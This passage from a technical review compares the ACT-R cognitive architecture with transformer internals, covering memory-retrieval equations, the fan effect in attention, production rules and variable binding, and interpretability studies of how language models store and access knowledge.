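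The router treated the word types differently. In the layer with the strongest effect, the mutual information between expert and word type was 0.115, compared with 0.027 for an untrained router. This relationship is still weak, because knowing how the router had distributed a word among the experts would remove at most about a tenth of the uncertainty about the word's type.

The pattern also did not fit a split between memory and rules, which should have set irregular forms apart from the other two types. The router treated irregular and regular forms most alike (a distance of 0.079, against 0.115 and 0.122 for the other pairs). Since both groups contain many past-tense verbs, it may have been responding to parts of speech. Gopinath and colleagues did not disable any experts, so they could not tell whether the preferences affected the model's output, and they do not claim that routers work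 like human memory systems. The study offers little support for an ACT-R-like division among experts.

### How well does ACT-R's division fit?

The best evidence that ACT-R's division applies to transformers comes from Peng and colleagues. They found that procedures and facts favoured different components, both in a small network trained from scratch and in a pretrained language model. The split between storage and access is also more specific than a claim that the two kinds of knowledge differ.

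ACT-R has a similar split. Anderson and colleagues think that the prefrontal region they pair with retrieval holds the cues for a memory search, while the facts are stored elsewhere in the brain. A retrieval also starts only when a rule requests it. Damage to the rules should therefore leave facts intact but impossible to retrieve, and relearning a few requests should restore recall of many facts, much as 1% replay did after VO training. Peng and colleagues compare their results with research on human memory but don't draw these parallels with ACT-R, and nobody has tested the parallels as predictions.

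The parallels are also incomplete. ACT-R's parts are separate enough to run alone, and *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* (Stocco, Rice and colleagues, 2023) points to software packages that contain only its declarative memory. In the transformer, removing any component destroyed both abilities. The Parkinson's patients remembered their training while failing at the task, but the network lost most of its access to facts when VO was changed to learn a new procedure.

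The components' roles also overlapped. Per trained weight, VO stored 82% as much new information as the MLPs did, and QK stored 55% as much. The full MLPs learned depth-first search almost as well as attention did. "Preferred sites" describes the components better than "modules", at least in networks of this size, which are tiny by current standards.

### Facts and procedures, or memory and prompt?

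The tasks also differed in where the network got its information. The random sequences had to come from its weights, while the graphs were in the prompt. Only attention moves information between positions, so any task that depends heavily on the prompt is likely to favour attention. The double dissociation may therefore be between information in the weights and information in the prompt, rather than between facts and procedures.

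The Qwen results do not rule this out, because all three procedural tasks also supplied their material in the prompt. One of them, answering from a passage, often requires little more than finding a fact and repeating it. In ACT-R, that would count mainly as reading, with very simple rules, yet the task favoured attention just as the more complicated procedures did.

Research on larger models has the same ambiguity. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model must answer with a letter. Disabling a single attention head reduced its score from 66% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Its average on six other tests of knowledge and common sense, which do not require it to pick a letter, stayed at 39%.

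The skill that appears separate from knowledge here is only finding the right letter in the prompt. The unchanged 39% is also weak evidence of separation, because guessing would average about 33% on those six tests, so the score could not have fallen much.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, come closer to separating the two explanations because their questions required models to combine two facts from memory. For example, to name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to recall Australia and then Canberra. In two models with about 70 billion parameters, the researchers found attention heads that seem to carry the intermediate answer to the next step. Disabling these heads did 39 to 89 times as much harm as disabling random heads.

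Strengthening such heads also corrected the answers to up to 52% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. The models already had the facts but failed to pass them on, which resembles the loss of access in Peng's network. The prompt contained neither fact, so attention does more than read the prompt. But the heads were still moving information between positions, as attention is designed to do, and it is unclear whether they also contain anything like a rule for combining facts.

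A variant of Peng's experiment could help to decide. The network would memorise some graphs in advance, then search them without seeing them in the prompt. ACT-R would use the same search rules whether a graph's lines came from the prompt or from memory. If the network works the same way, resetting attention should impair both kinds of search, and practice on graphs in the prompt should improve the search of memorised ones. If the two skills relied on different components, the network would, unlike ACT-R, have divided its labour by where the information came from.

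## Memory retrieval: does attention follow ACT-R's equations?

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, attention seemed to provide much of a transformer's access to stored facts. ACT-R describes memory access unusually exactly, with equations for how available each memory is at any moment and how long it takes to retrieve. Psychologists have compared these equations with human data for decades. Like ACT-R's retrieval process, an attention head compares a cue with many stored items at once and favours the best matches, so several researchers have proposed it as a model of human memory retrieval. If they are right, the conditions that make a memory hard for people to retrieve should affect attention in the same way and by similar amounts.

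An attention head can attend only to text in the model's context, so the comparison works best for facts in the prompt. It applies less well to facts learned in training, which seem to be stored mostly in the MLPs.

### ACT-R's memory equations

The activation of chunk *i* has two parts:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

The first part, *B<sub>i</sub>*, is the base-level activation, which depends on the chunk's history. The second, spreading activation, depends on what the person has in mind now. Each cue *j* contributes its attentional weight, *W<sub>j</sub>*, multiplied by the strength of its association with the chunk, *S<sub>ji</sub>*.

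The equation for base-level activation is

$$B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}$$

where *t<sub>k</sub>* is the time since the *k*th use of the chunk and *d* is a decay rate, usually 0.5. If someone has used a phone number once, 100 seconds ago, its base-level activation is ln 0.1 = −2.30. With two uses, both about 100 seconds ago, it is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If the second use was only 4 seconds ago, it is ln(0.1 + 0.5) = −0.51. Frequency and recency therefore both help.

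This equation contradicts the well-known finding that people remember better if they space out their study sessions. In the equation, a longer gap only means that the first session was longer ago, so it predicts worse memory. Stocco and colleagues describe the usual fix, which makes a new trace decay faster if the chunk was already very active when the person studied it again.

The strength of an association depends on the fan, the number of facts in which the cue occurs:

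$$S_{ji} = S - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

Here *S* is the maximum strength. Retrieval time then falls exponentially as activation rises:

$$T_i = F e^{-A_i}$$

where *F* is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose someone has learned that the hippie is in the park, and "hippie" is the only cue, with a weight of 1. If this is the only fact they know about the hippie, the cue contributes *S*. If they have also learned that the hippie is in the church and the bank, the fan is 3 and the cue contributes *S* − ln 3, or about *S* − 1.10. Retrieval then takes e<sup>1.10</sup>, or about three, times as long. This is how ACT-R explains the fan effect, which Anderson discovered in 1974.

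In a typical experiment, people see a whole sentence and say whether they studied it. The sentence gives them two cues, "hippie" and "park", and ACT-R gives each a weight of ½. Raising the fan of one cue from 1 to 3 lowers activation by 0.55, and raising both lowers it by 1.10.

The effect on response times is smaller because people also have to read the sentence and press a key. Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, in *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, list the settings of the model that ACT-R's developers use for teaching. With these, people should take about 1.10 seconds to recognise a sentence if both fans are 1, and 1.35 seconds if both are 3. (Retrieval time only doubles in this model, because the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) adds one to each fan for the concept's association with itself.)

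The equations come from Anderson's assumption that memory is close to optimal for its environment. Activation estimates the log odds that a person will need a memory now. Base-level activation gives the odds before any cues, and each cue then adjusts them. A cue that occurs in only one fact is good evidence that the person needs that fact, and the evidence weakens as the cue occurs in more facts. The power-law decay also has an empirical basis, since Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that the chance of a word reappearing in *New York Times* headlines, or of another email arriving from the same sender, falls with time in roughly this way.

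*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) points out that a language model has a similar task, since it learns to predict the next token. Training might therefore lead it to a similar solution without anyone designing it.

### The fan effect in attention

If *f* keys match a query equally well and no others match at all, softmax gives each a weight of 1/*f*. The logarithm of 1/*f* is −ln *f*, which equals ACT-R's penalty for a single cue of weight 1.

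Frequency works similarly. If a prompt contains *n* copies of a fact, their combined odds are *n* times those of one copy, so the log odds rise by ln *n*. ACT-R gives the same increase for *n* uses of the same age. The softmax formula has no recency term corresponding to ACT-R's decay. A head can learn to give nearby tokens more weight, but that weight need not follow a power law.

ACT-R has an optional mechanism, which Stocco and colleagues call blending, that works much like an attention head's output. Ordinary retrieval returns one chunk, but blending returns a compromise between several, weighted by each one's probability of retrieval. If a person remembers waiting 10 minutes for a bus one day and 20 minutes another, and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the blended memory is 13 minutes. An attention head likewise returns a weighted average of values.

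The likeness weakens when a question contains two cues. The following derivation is original rather than a result from the literature. Suppose that a head searches for "hippie" and "park" together, and that each matching cue adds *g* to a fact's score. The target fact matches both cues and scores 2*g*. Each cue also occurs in *f* − 1 other facts, so there are 2(*f* − 1) competitors, each of which scores *g*. Ignoring facts that match neither cue, the target's weight is

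$$a = \frac{e^{2g}}{e^{2g} + 2(f-1)e^{g}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2(f-1)e^{-g}}$$

The gain, *g*, measures how sharply the head separates good matches from partial ones. The table compares two values of *g* with ACT-R's prediction for the same question:

| Fan of each cue | Weight on the target, *g* = 1 | Weight on the target, *g* = 5 | ACT-R's retrieval time, relative to fan 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
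| 3 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 20 |

Interference is severe when the gain is low, and unrelated facts would make it worse. With a high gain, interference almost disappears at a fan of 3 and is modest even at 20. Training can raise the gain by increasing the query-key weights.

ACT-R predicts more interference than attention does because it has two sources of interference. The first is competition. In Fisher and colleagues' account, the chunks that fit a retrieval request compete, and a softmax gives each one's probability of being retrieved. Attention has this competition too. The second source is specific to ACT-R, where each cue's activation is divided among all the facts it occurs in before they compete, so the advantage of matching a cue shrinks as the fan grows. In the derivation above, attention's advantage for matching a cue, *g*, doesn't depend on the fan, so a sharp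 enough head can put nearly all its weight on the target, the only fact that matches both cues.

A transformer might still behave as ACT-R predicts if it used one head to look up "hippie" and another to look up "park". Each head would then give the target a weight of only 1/*f*. The formula for attention permits either arrangement, so researchers have to find out which one a trained model uses.

### Testing models like human participants

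The simplest approach is to give a language model a memory experiment. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave several models lists containing half the members of a category, such as birds, then asked whether a particular member was on the list. They expected typical members, which share features with many others, to make the models more uncertain.

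Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less confident in answering "absent" for a bird missing from the list if the bird was typical. Neither showed the expected effect for birds on the list. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can be nearly certain when it finds a listed bird, but is less certain when it fails to find one. Sharp attention would also produce this pattern. But typicality is only an indirect measure of fan, and most of the models showed no clear effect of any kind.

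Cao and colleagues, in a study they have since revised, varied the fan directly and over a much wider range. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a list of 980 pairs of made-up objects and locations. Each object and each location occurred in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 pairs. The model then had to classify 1,960 pairs as old or new. Half were from the list, and half were foils that recombined its objects and locations. The researchers repeated this with five sets of names and calculated the log odds that the model gave to "old" over "new" for each pair.

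| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs judged old (hits) | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined pairs judged old (false alarms) | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average log odds for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average log odds for recombined pairs | −4.7 | about 0 |

Like people, GPT-4.1 got worse as the fan increased. It still recognised nearly every pair it had seen, but it accepted more of the pairs it had not seen.

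Fisher and colleagues derived ACT-R's predictions for large fans from a model that retrieves a fact about the person in the question and answers "no" if the location is wrong. At a fan of 20, nineteen of the twenty facts about the person have the wrong location for a studied pair. With the strongest associations they considered, their formulas predict about 22% hits and under 3% false alarms, whereas GPT-4.1 had 98.8% hits and 52.5% false alarms. With weaker associations, the model either misses even more studied pairs or mostly guesses. A different ACT-R task model might do better, for instance by using both cues to select candidates, but the activation of studied pairs would still fall with fan, while GPT-4.1's log odds for studied pairs rose.

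Cao and colleagues write in their introduction that the results align closely with ACT-R, but they argue more convincingly in their discussion that global matching, another family of theories, explains them better. In global matching, a person compares the question with everything in memory and adds up the similarities, so a recombined pair feels familiar if its object and location have each appeared in many other pairs. Studied pairs should also feel more familiar as the fan rises, and their log odds did increase.

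None of this refutes ACT-R as a theory of people. Nobody seems to have tested people at such large fans, partly because learning the material would take too long. Fisher and colleagues estimate that the study phase would take 0.7 to 2.1 hours for a fan of 25 and 11 to 33 hours for a fan of 100. The human data for small fans are mixed. Cao and colleagues cite two older experiments in which false alarms rose with fan, but hits fell in only one. ACT-R's best-known successes also concern response times, which have no direct counterpart in this experiment.

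The study also can't show what attention was doing, because Cao and colleagues measured only the probabilities of GPT-4.1's answers. The false alarms could come from attention, from the MLPs, or from a general tendency to answer "old" when a pair looks familiar. There is some sign of such a tendency, since false alarms rose from 12.7% in the first stretch of questions in each test to 64.9% in the last, while hits stayed high. The questions were in random order, so this rise does not explain the effect of fan, but it shows that a longer conversation can produce much the same errors.

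Cao and colleagues also looked for the U-shaped curve seen in human recall, where people remember the beginning and end of a list best. They did not find it in lists of 12 words, but the model recognised every word, so the test could not have shown a curve. With much longer inputs, other researchers have found that language models use information in the middle less well than information at either end, so position can matter to these models.

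In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared people with document retrievers, the search systems that find relevant passages for a language model. They taught 112 people facts such as "The lawyer is in the park", then tested whether people recognised those facts. At fans of 1, 2 and 4, people were right 91.2%, 82.4% and 71.8% of the time. DPR, a standard retriever that uses transformers to turn text into vectors it can compare, was right 94.1%, 76.3% and 58.2% of the time at the same fans, and 44.7% at a fan of 8.

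For both people and DPR, a logarithmic curve fitted the decline better than a power law, which is consistent with ACT-R's *S* − ln(fan). But the two declines are not directly comparable, because people saw whole sentences while DPR received only a person's name as its cue. A name alone cannot identify one of several facts about that person, so interference was almost inevitable.

### Attention and reading

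Most researchers who look at attention itself study how people read. When readers reach a verb, they often have to recall a subject from several words earlier. In one theory, cue-based retrieval, the verb supplies cues, such as "subject" and "plural", and the reader retrieves the item that matches them best. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) traces this theory to an ACT-R model of sentence processing that Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth published in 2005.

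The theory explains why people more readily accept "The key to the cabinets are rusty" than "The key to the cabinet are rusty", although both are ungrammatical. "Key" matches the cue "subject", but "cabinets" matches the cue "plural", so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and miss the error.

In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Lewis proposed that attention works in the same way, with the query as the cues and the keys as the features of words in memory. They found heads in GPT-2 that tended to link verbs to their subjects, and the attention of these heads showed the kind of interference that the theory predicts. No one had to choose the cues by hand, as builders of earlier cue-based models did.

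In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) raised a serious objection to treating each attention head as performing a retrieval. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it would perform 144 retrievals for every word, while Lewis and Vasishth's theory allows only one or two. The limit of one retrieval at a time is among ACT-R's main bottlenecks. It is also unclear how to combine the heads into one measure of difficulty, since one head might show interference from grammar and another from meaning.

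Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward, and gave it a single attention head. The head learned to link verbs to their subjects much more often than chance. It also showed interference from both grammar and meaning, as people do. In people, interference from meaning makes "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" seem more plausible than "The drawer with the handle cut the bread", because a knife can cut. Versions of the network without attention were worse at predicting the next word.

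This shows that one retrieval per word can be enough to reproduce these effects. Timkey and Linzen imposed that limit, so their result doesn't show that ordinary transformers work under it.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, asked whether attention could predict how long people spend on each word of a story. They measured how widely a head spreads its attention. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share that goes to earlier word *j*, and there are *n* earlier words, the measure is

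$$H = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log_2 p_j}{\log_2 n}$$

This normalised entropy is 0 if one word gets all the attention and 1 if every word gets an equal share. If four earlier words get 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the attention, it is 0.12. A high value should mean that several words are competing, so people should read more slowly.

The researchers trained two transformers with 252 million parameters each. One was an ordinary language model. The other, a Transformer Grammar, also built the grammatical structure of each sentence and could attend to a whole phrase, such as "the blue bird", as one unit. The reading times came from 180 people who read ten stories.

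Wider attention predicted slower reading, even after the researchers accounted for word length, frequency and how surprising each word was. An increase of one standard deviation went with an extra 1.8 milliseconds per word for the ordinary transformer and 2.9 for the Transformer Grammar, against an average reading time of 335 milliseconds. The Transformer Grammar also improved the statistical fit more, by 96.3 units of log-likelihood compared with 35.2 for the ordinary transformer. Each model explained some variation that the other did not, which suggests that people retrieve both words and phrases.

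The effects are small, though they come from over 700,000 reading times. They support the idea that retrieval from memory slows reading, and that attention captures some of the competition involved. But Yoshida and colleagues did not test ACT-R's equations, in which retrieval time depends on activation, not entropy. A correlation with human reading times also doesn't show that attention does the same job inside the network as retrieval does in people.

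Decay is also hard to tell apart from interference in natural text, because more distant words usually have more words in between. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) separates explanations based on distance from those based on similar content, and notes that researchers had not yet systematically tested content-based interference in transformer models of reading.

### Swapping keys and values

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention directly in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*. They started from Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's 1973 encoding specificity principle, which holds that people remember something more easily if the cues available at recall overlap with those present when they learned it. Dinh and colleagues suggested that in a transformer, queries carry the cues, keys index the memories and values hold the content.

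To test this, they took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, and ran them through models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. While a model read one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt.

- With the other prompt's values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.
- With both its keys and its values, they always did.
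- With only its keys, they rarely gave its answer, but they got their own prompt right only about 30% to 40% of the time.

Dinh and colleagues compare the last result to a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the memory is intact but the person can't find it. The comparison is reasonable because the original values were still there. The swap also shows that the keys matter for finding the right content.

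The other two results are less informative. A head's output is an average of its values, so replacing the values is bound to change what the model receives. Replacing both keys and values cuts off nearly all information about the original prompt, because only attention moves information between positions. We would therefore expect the models to give the other answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers used passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word. They disabled the keys for distinctive words, such as "Alice" and "Dinah" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so that other words could no longer attend to them through the selected heads. In most of the models, this harmed recall more than disabling the keys for the same number of random words. These memories were in the models' weights, so the result supports the idea that attention provides the cues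 for retrieving them.

But neither experiment varied fan, frequency or recency, so neither can show whether attention follows ACT-R's equations. A direct test would use a model whose weights are public. A researcher could find a head that attends from a question to the fact that answers it, add more facts about the same person, and measure how the attention weight on the answering fact changes. If any interference comes only from competition within the head, it should disappear when the researcher stops the head from attending to the other facts. In ACT-R, those facts would still divide the cue's activation even if the retrieval request ruled them out, so some interference should remain.

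### Other theories of memory also fit attention

The formula for attention is general enough to fit many theories in which a cue is compared with stored items. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) derives a close match between attention and Pentti Kanerva's theory of memory under certain conditions, and reports that GPT-2 meets them. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) rewrites memory retrieval in a model of the hippocampus as attention without the softmax. Cao and colleagues mention a third match, with modern Hopfield networks, which complete a stored pattern from part of it.

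The fan effect is not unique to ACT-R either. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes models of it in both ACT-R and Soar. The Soar model has no spreading activation and instead takes extra processing cycles when several memories match. A fan effect in a transformer would therefore be weak evidence for ACT-R unless the size of the effect also followed ACT-R's equations.

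*Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (Salvatore and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed rival mapping. It starts from the Context Maintenance and Retrieval model (CMR), a theory of how people recall lists. In CMR, a person's mental context drifts slowly as they study, and each word becomes linked to the context at that moment. Recalling "dog" brings back the context in which the person studied it, which helps them recall the words that came just before and after.

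Salvatore and Zhang matched this model, equation by equation, to a recurrent network that uses attention. The network's running summary corresponds to the drifting context, and attention corresponds to retrieving an earlier context. After training, the network reproduced human recall about as well as CMR did, including the tendency to recall neighbouring words together. The ACT-R equations given above don't link words just because they were adjacent in a list, though an ACT-R task model could add such links as cues.

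The mapping does not fully carry over to transformers, because the drifting context comes from the recurrent part of the network, which transformers lack. But induction heads, a common type of attention head in transformers, use order in a similar way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This is closer to CMR's return to an earlier context than to anything in ACT-R's activation equation.

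## Rules and buffers: do transformers work like a production system?

In ACT-R, a retrieval begins only when a rule requests it, and another rule has to act on the result. The theory's strongest claim about architecture is that one rule fires at a time, selected partly by learned utilities, and that modules communicate only through small buffers. A production system is a program that repeatedly matches if-then rules against a shared workspace. A transformer does not look like one, because its heads all work at once and write to a wide shared vector.

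### How ACT-R chooses and merges rules

In each cycle, ACT-R compares the conditions of all its rules with the buffers. Many rules contain variables, like the X and Y in the counting rule, and matching gives these variables their values. If several rules match, the probability that rule *i* fires is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the rule's utility, *s* is the amount of noise, and the sum covers the matching rules. Someone facing 7x = 35 might have one rule that retrieves 35 / 7 and another that counts up in sevens. If their utilities are 10 and 8 and *s* is 1, the retrieval rule fires about 80% of the time. This is the same softmax function that attention uses, but an attention head blends all the values according to their weights, while ACT-R picks one rule and the others do nothing in that cycle.

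Utilities change with experience. After a reward, each rule that contributed to it is updated by

$$U_i \leftarrow U_i + \alpha\,(R_i - U_i)$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward minus the time since the rule fired, and *α* is a learning rate, often 0.2. If a reward of 14 arrives two seconds after the retrieval rule fires, *R<sub>i</sub>* is 12 and the rule's utility rises from 10 to 10.4. Rules that lead quickly to success therefore fire more often.

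When practice merges the retrieval rule with the rule that uses its answer, the merged rule normally starts with a utility of zero. Each time ACT-R creates it again, its utility moves towards that of the original rule by the same formula. If the original rule's utility is 10, the merged rule's is 2.0 after one repetition and 8.9 after ten, so the merged rule takes over gradually.

Variables let one rule handle many cases. Stocco, Lebiere and colleagues, in *The Role of the Basal Ganglia–Anterior Prefrontal Circuit*, studied an extreme case, in which people follow instructions they have never seen before. Participants learned letter codes for five arithmetic operations and then solved problems such as AExDy, which meant (x / 3) × (y + 1). The ACT-R model represents the instructions as chunks, and a few general rules carry them out.

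The researchers also built a neural model of how the brain might do this, in which the striatum connects source regions to destination regions like a switchboard. Firing a rule means copying the contents of one region into another. Both models predicted more activity in the basal ganglia when people worked through a new problem than when they read it, but no such difference for practised problems. The scans showed this pattern, but the study had only ten participants and used a lenient statistical threshold.

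An attention head also copies information from one place to another, depending on a match. This makes it a plausible part for building rules.

### Compiling rules into a transformer

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) present PSL, a programming language they designed for production systems, and compilers that turn PSL programs into the weights of a transformer.

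In one example, the prompt shows that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)". It then gives a new sentence, "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". To produce it, the network has to recognise the template "x was V by y" and rearrange its parts as "V (y, x)".

In this framework, the running vector at each position holds a set of variables, such as the word itself, the part of the template it belongs to, and its place within that part. Suppose that the network has written "chased (a small black" and needs the next word. A simplified rule for this step would be:

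- If the current word is number *n* in part y,
- then find word *n* + 1 of part y in the new sentence and write it next.

"Black" is the third word of part y, so the query at that position specifies "part y, word 4". The key at "cat" contains those values, so attention goes to "cat" and the value vector supplies that word. Each layer implements one rule. The match between query and key tests the rule's condition, and the value vector carries out its action.

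This proves that a type of transformer can run production rules exactly. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that PSL can express any computable function. But that includes programs that work nothing like ACT-R, so the proof gives no reason to expect ACT-R's rules in particular. It also doesn't show that training produces such rules. Smolensky and colleagues stress that they studied what transformers can compute, not what transformers learn.

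Their transformer also differs from an ordinary one in that it has no MLPs and each head attends to exactly one position instead of spreading its attention. It differs from ACT-R because its rules run in a fixed order without competing on utility, and every position has its own set of variables, so the workspace grows with the text.

### Abstract variables in a trained model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something like rules with variables in the language model Llama3-70B. They gave it sequences of random words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", for example, "cup key" should continue with "cup". The model was right 95% of the time, and it could not have relied on associations between the words.

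The researchers found three kinds of attention head that seem to do the work in sequence:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" mark the third word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

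To identify the first two kinds, Yang and colleagues patched activity between prompts that used the same words in different roles. An ABB version of the example above would be "dog cat cat", "pen sun sun", "key cup". The right continuation is "cup" in both versions. But if a head carries the role B, copying its activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should push the model towards "key", the B word in the ABA prompt. Because "key" is wrong for both prompts, this shift would be good evidence that the head carries the role and not the word. Patching a small set of heads produced this shift.

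Ablation on new prompts confirmed that these heads contribute to the right answer. As the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer fell rapidly to zero. They had to disable almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same result.

This is probably the closest finding in trained models to a production rule, because the same heads handle arbitrary words and what they copy depends on a condition. But the work is spread over many heads in different layers, whereas an ACT-R rule fires as a unit. The first two kinds of head also carry some information about the particular words, so their variables are not perfectly abstract. The predicted role is a little like the contents of a buffer, since later heads act on it, but the experiments did not test whether it passes through a narrow channel.

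At Leshinskaya and Webb's symposium, Gustaw Opiełka and Claire Stevenson described attention heads that represent relations such as "opposite of" in much the same way across languages and question formats. These heads did not linearly encode "comes after", the relation in the counting example, so a model may have abstract variables for some relations but not others.

### Varied data matters more than attention

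Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out where such mechanisms come from. Most of the networks were the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers changed the activity at the third word of the example by subtracting the average activity for one role and adding the average for the other, then measured how often the network switched to the answer that the other pattern required.

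| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

More varied data made the network much more likely to represent roles separately from words. When each word appeared in only one role during training, almost no answers switched. The network was still nearly perfect on prompts like its training prompts, so measuring its performance alone would not have shown that it lacked separate representations of roles.

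A plain MLP with no attention, given all the words at once, also switched its answer every time. The similarity between attention and rule matching therefore can't be the main reason networks learn abstract roles, although the transformer learned the task in about half as many steps.

The small transformers developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found, but not the other two kinds. Instead, they gradually rotated the representations of the two candidate words until the output layer could read the right one. Two networks can therefore infer the same rule in a similar way but apply it differently.

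The networks also learned in a different order from ACT-R. Those with small vocabularies first relied on statistics about particular words and developed abstract roles only after much more training, whereas practice in ACT-R mostly turns general rules into specific ones.

### Keeping track of what belongs together

A rule that uses two pieces of information needs a record that they belong together. In ACT-R, a chunk provides this by holding both in its slots. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models keep track of such links. They used short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. The task was to name the city each person lives in.

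Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a label, which they called a binding ID, to each name and the same label to the matching country. Binding IDs are vectors, so the researchers could estimate the difference between two of them by averaging over many texts, then add or subtract that difference to switch the labels.

In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, switching the labels on the countries alone reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%. The model put Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. Switching the labels on the names alone had the same effect. Switching both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between labels matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

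The labels also partly transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, the model was right 88% of the time with labels taken from the same task, 80% with labels from a task about fruits, and 47% with labels from short biographies. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

Like a chunk's slots, binding IDs record that Bob and Thailand belong to the same fact. They are neither rules nor buffers. Several labelled pairs are available at once, so the prompt is more like a small declarative memory than a buffer that holds one chunk.

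Such labels are also only part of the explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by an item's place in the list worked well near the beginning and end but became unreliable in the middle. The models also used the identity of the paired item, as in looking up "Bob" to find "Thailand", and a direct pointer to the answer.

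### Registers and gates

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained small transformers on a task that needs something more like buffers. The network had to keep track of two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step it received an instruction, the name of a register and a new symbol, and had to output whether the symbol matched the one in that register. The instruction, "store" or "ignore", determined whether the new symbol would replace the old one.

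The network had two layers with two heads each and no MLPs, and the version that the researchers analysed got every test answer right. They used path patching, which changes the information flowing from one component to another and leaves everything else alone:

- When they changed "store" to "ignore" in the keys for a stored symbol, the network stopped attending to that symbol.
- When they changed the name of the register in the query, the network read from the other register.

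Both changes worked in every test. Traylor and colleagues compare the keys to gates that control what enters working memory, and the queries to gates that control what leaves it. In theories of the brain, the basal ganglia operate such gates; in ACT-R, production rules have that role.

These registers are the best evidence here for something like a buffer. Each has an address and changeable content that other parts of the network depend on. But storing a new symbol does not remove the old one. When the researchers changed the register label on the latest stored symbol, the network used an earlier symbol stored in the correct register. In effect, it determines each register's contents by searching the history of the task. An ACT-R buffer holds only its current chunk, so a rule would have to retrieve an earlier one from declarative memory.

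Networks could also do the task well without gating. The researchers trained 20 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Five got every answer right, and three of those quickly learned to pass both gating tests perfectly. The other 15 scored at least 94% on the task, but many failed the gating tests, with scores as low as 49%. So training does not reliably produce the same mechanism, even with the same design and data.

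### Many small rules at once

None of these experiments found a point at which the network selects one rule and holds back the others. Research on arithmetic provides fairly direct evidence against such a point. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

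About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division.

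Such neurons can together determine an answer that none could determine alone. Suppose one favours results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third.

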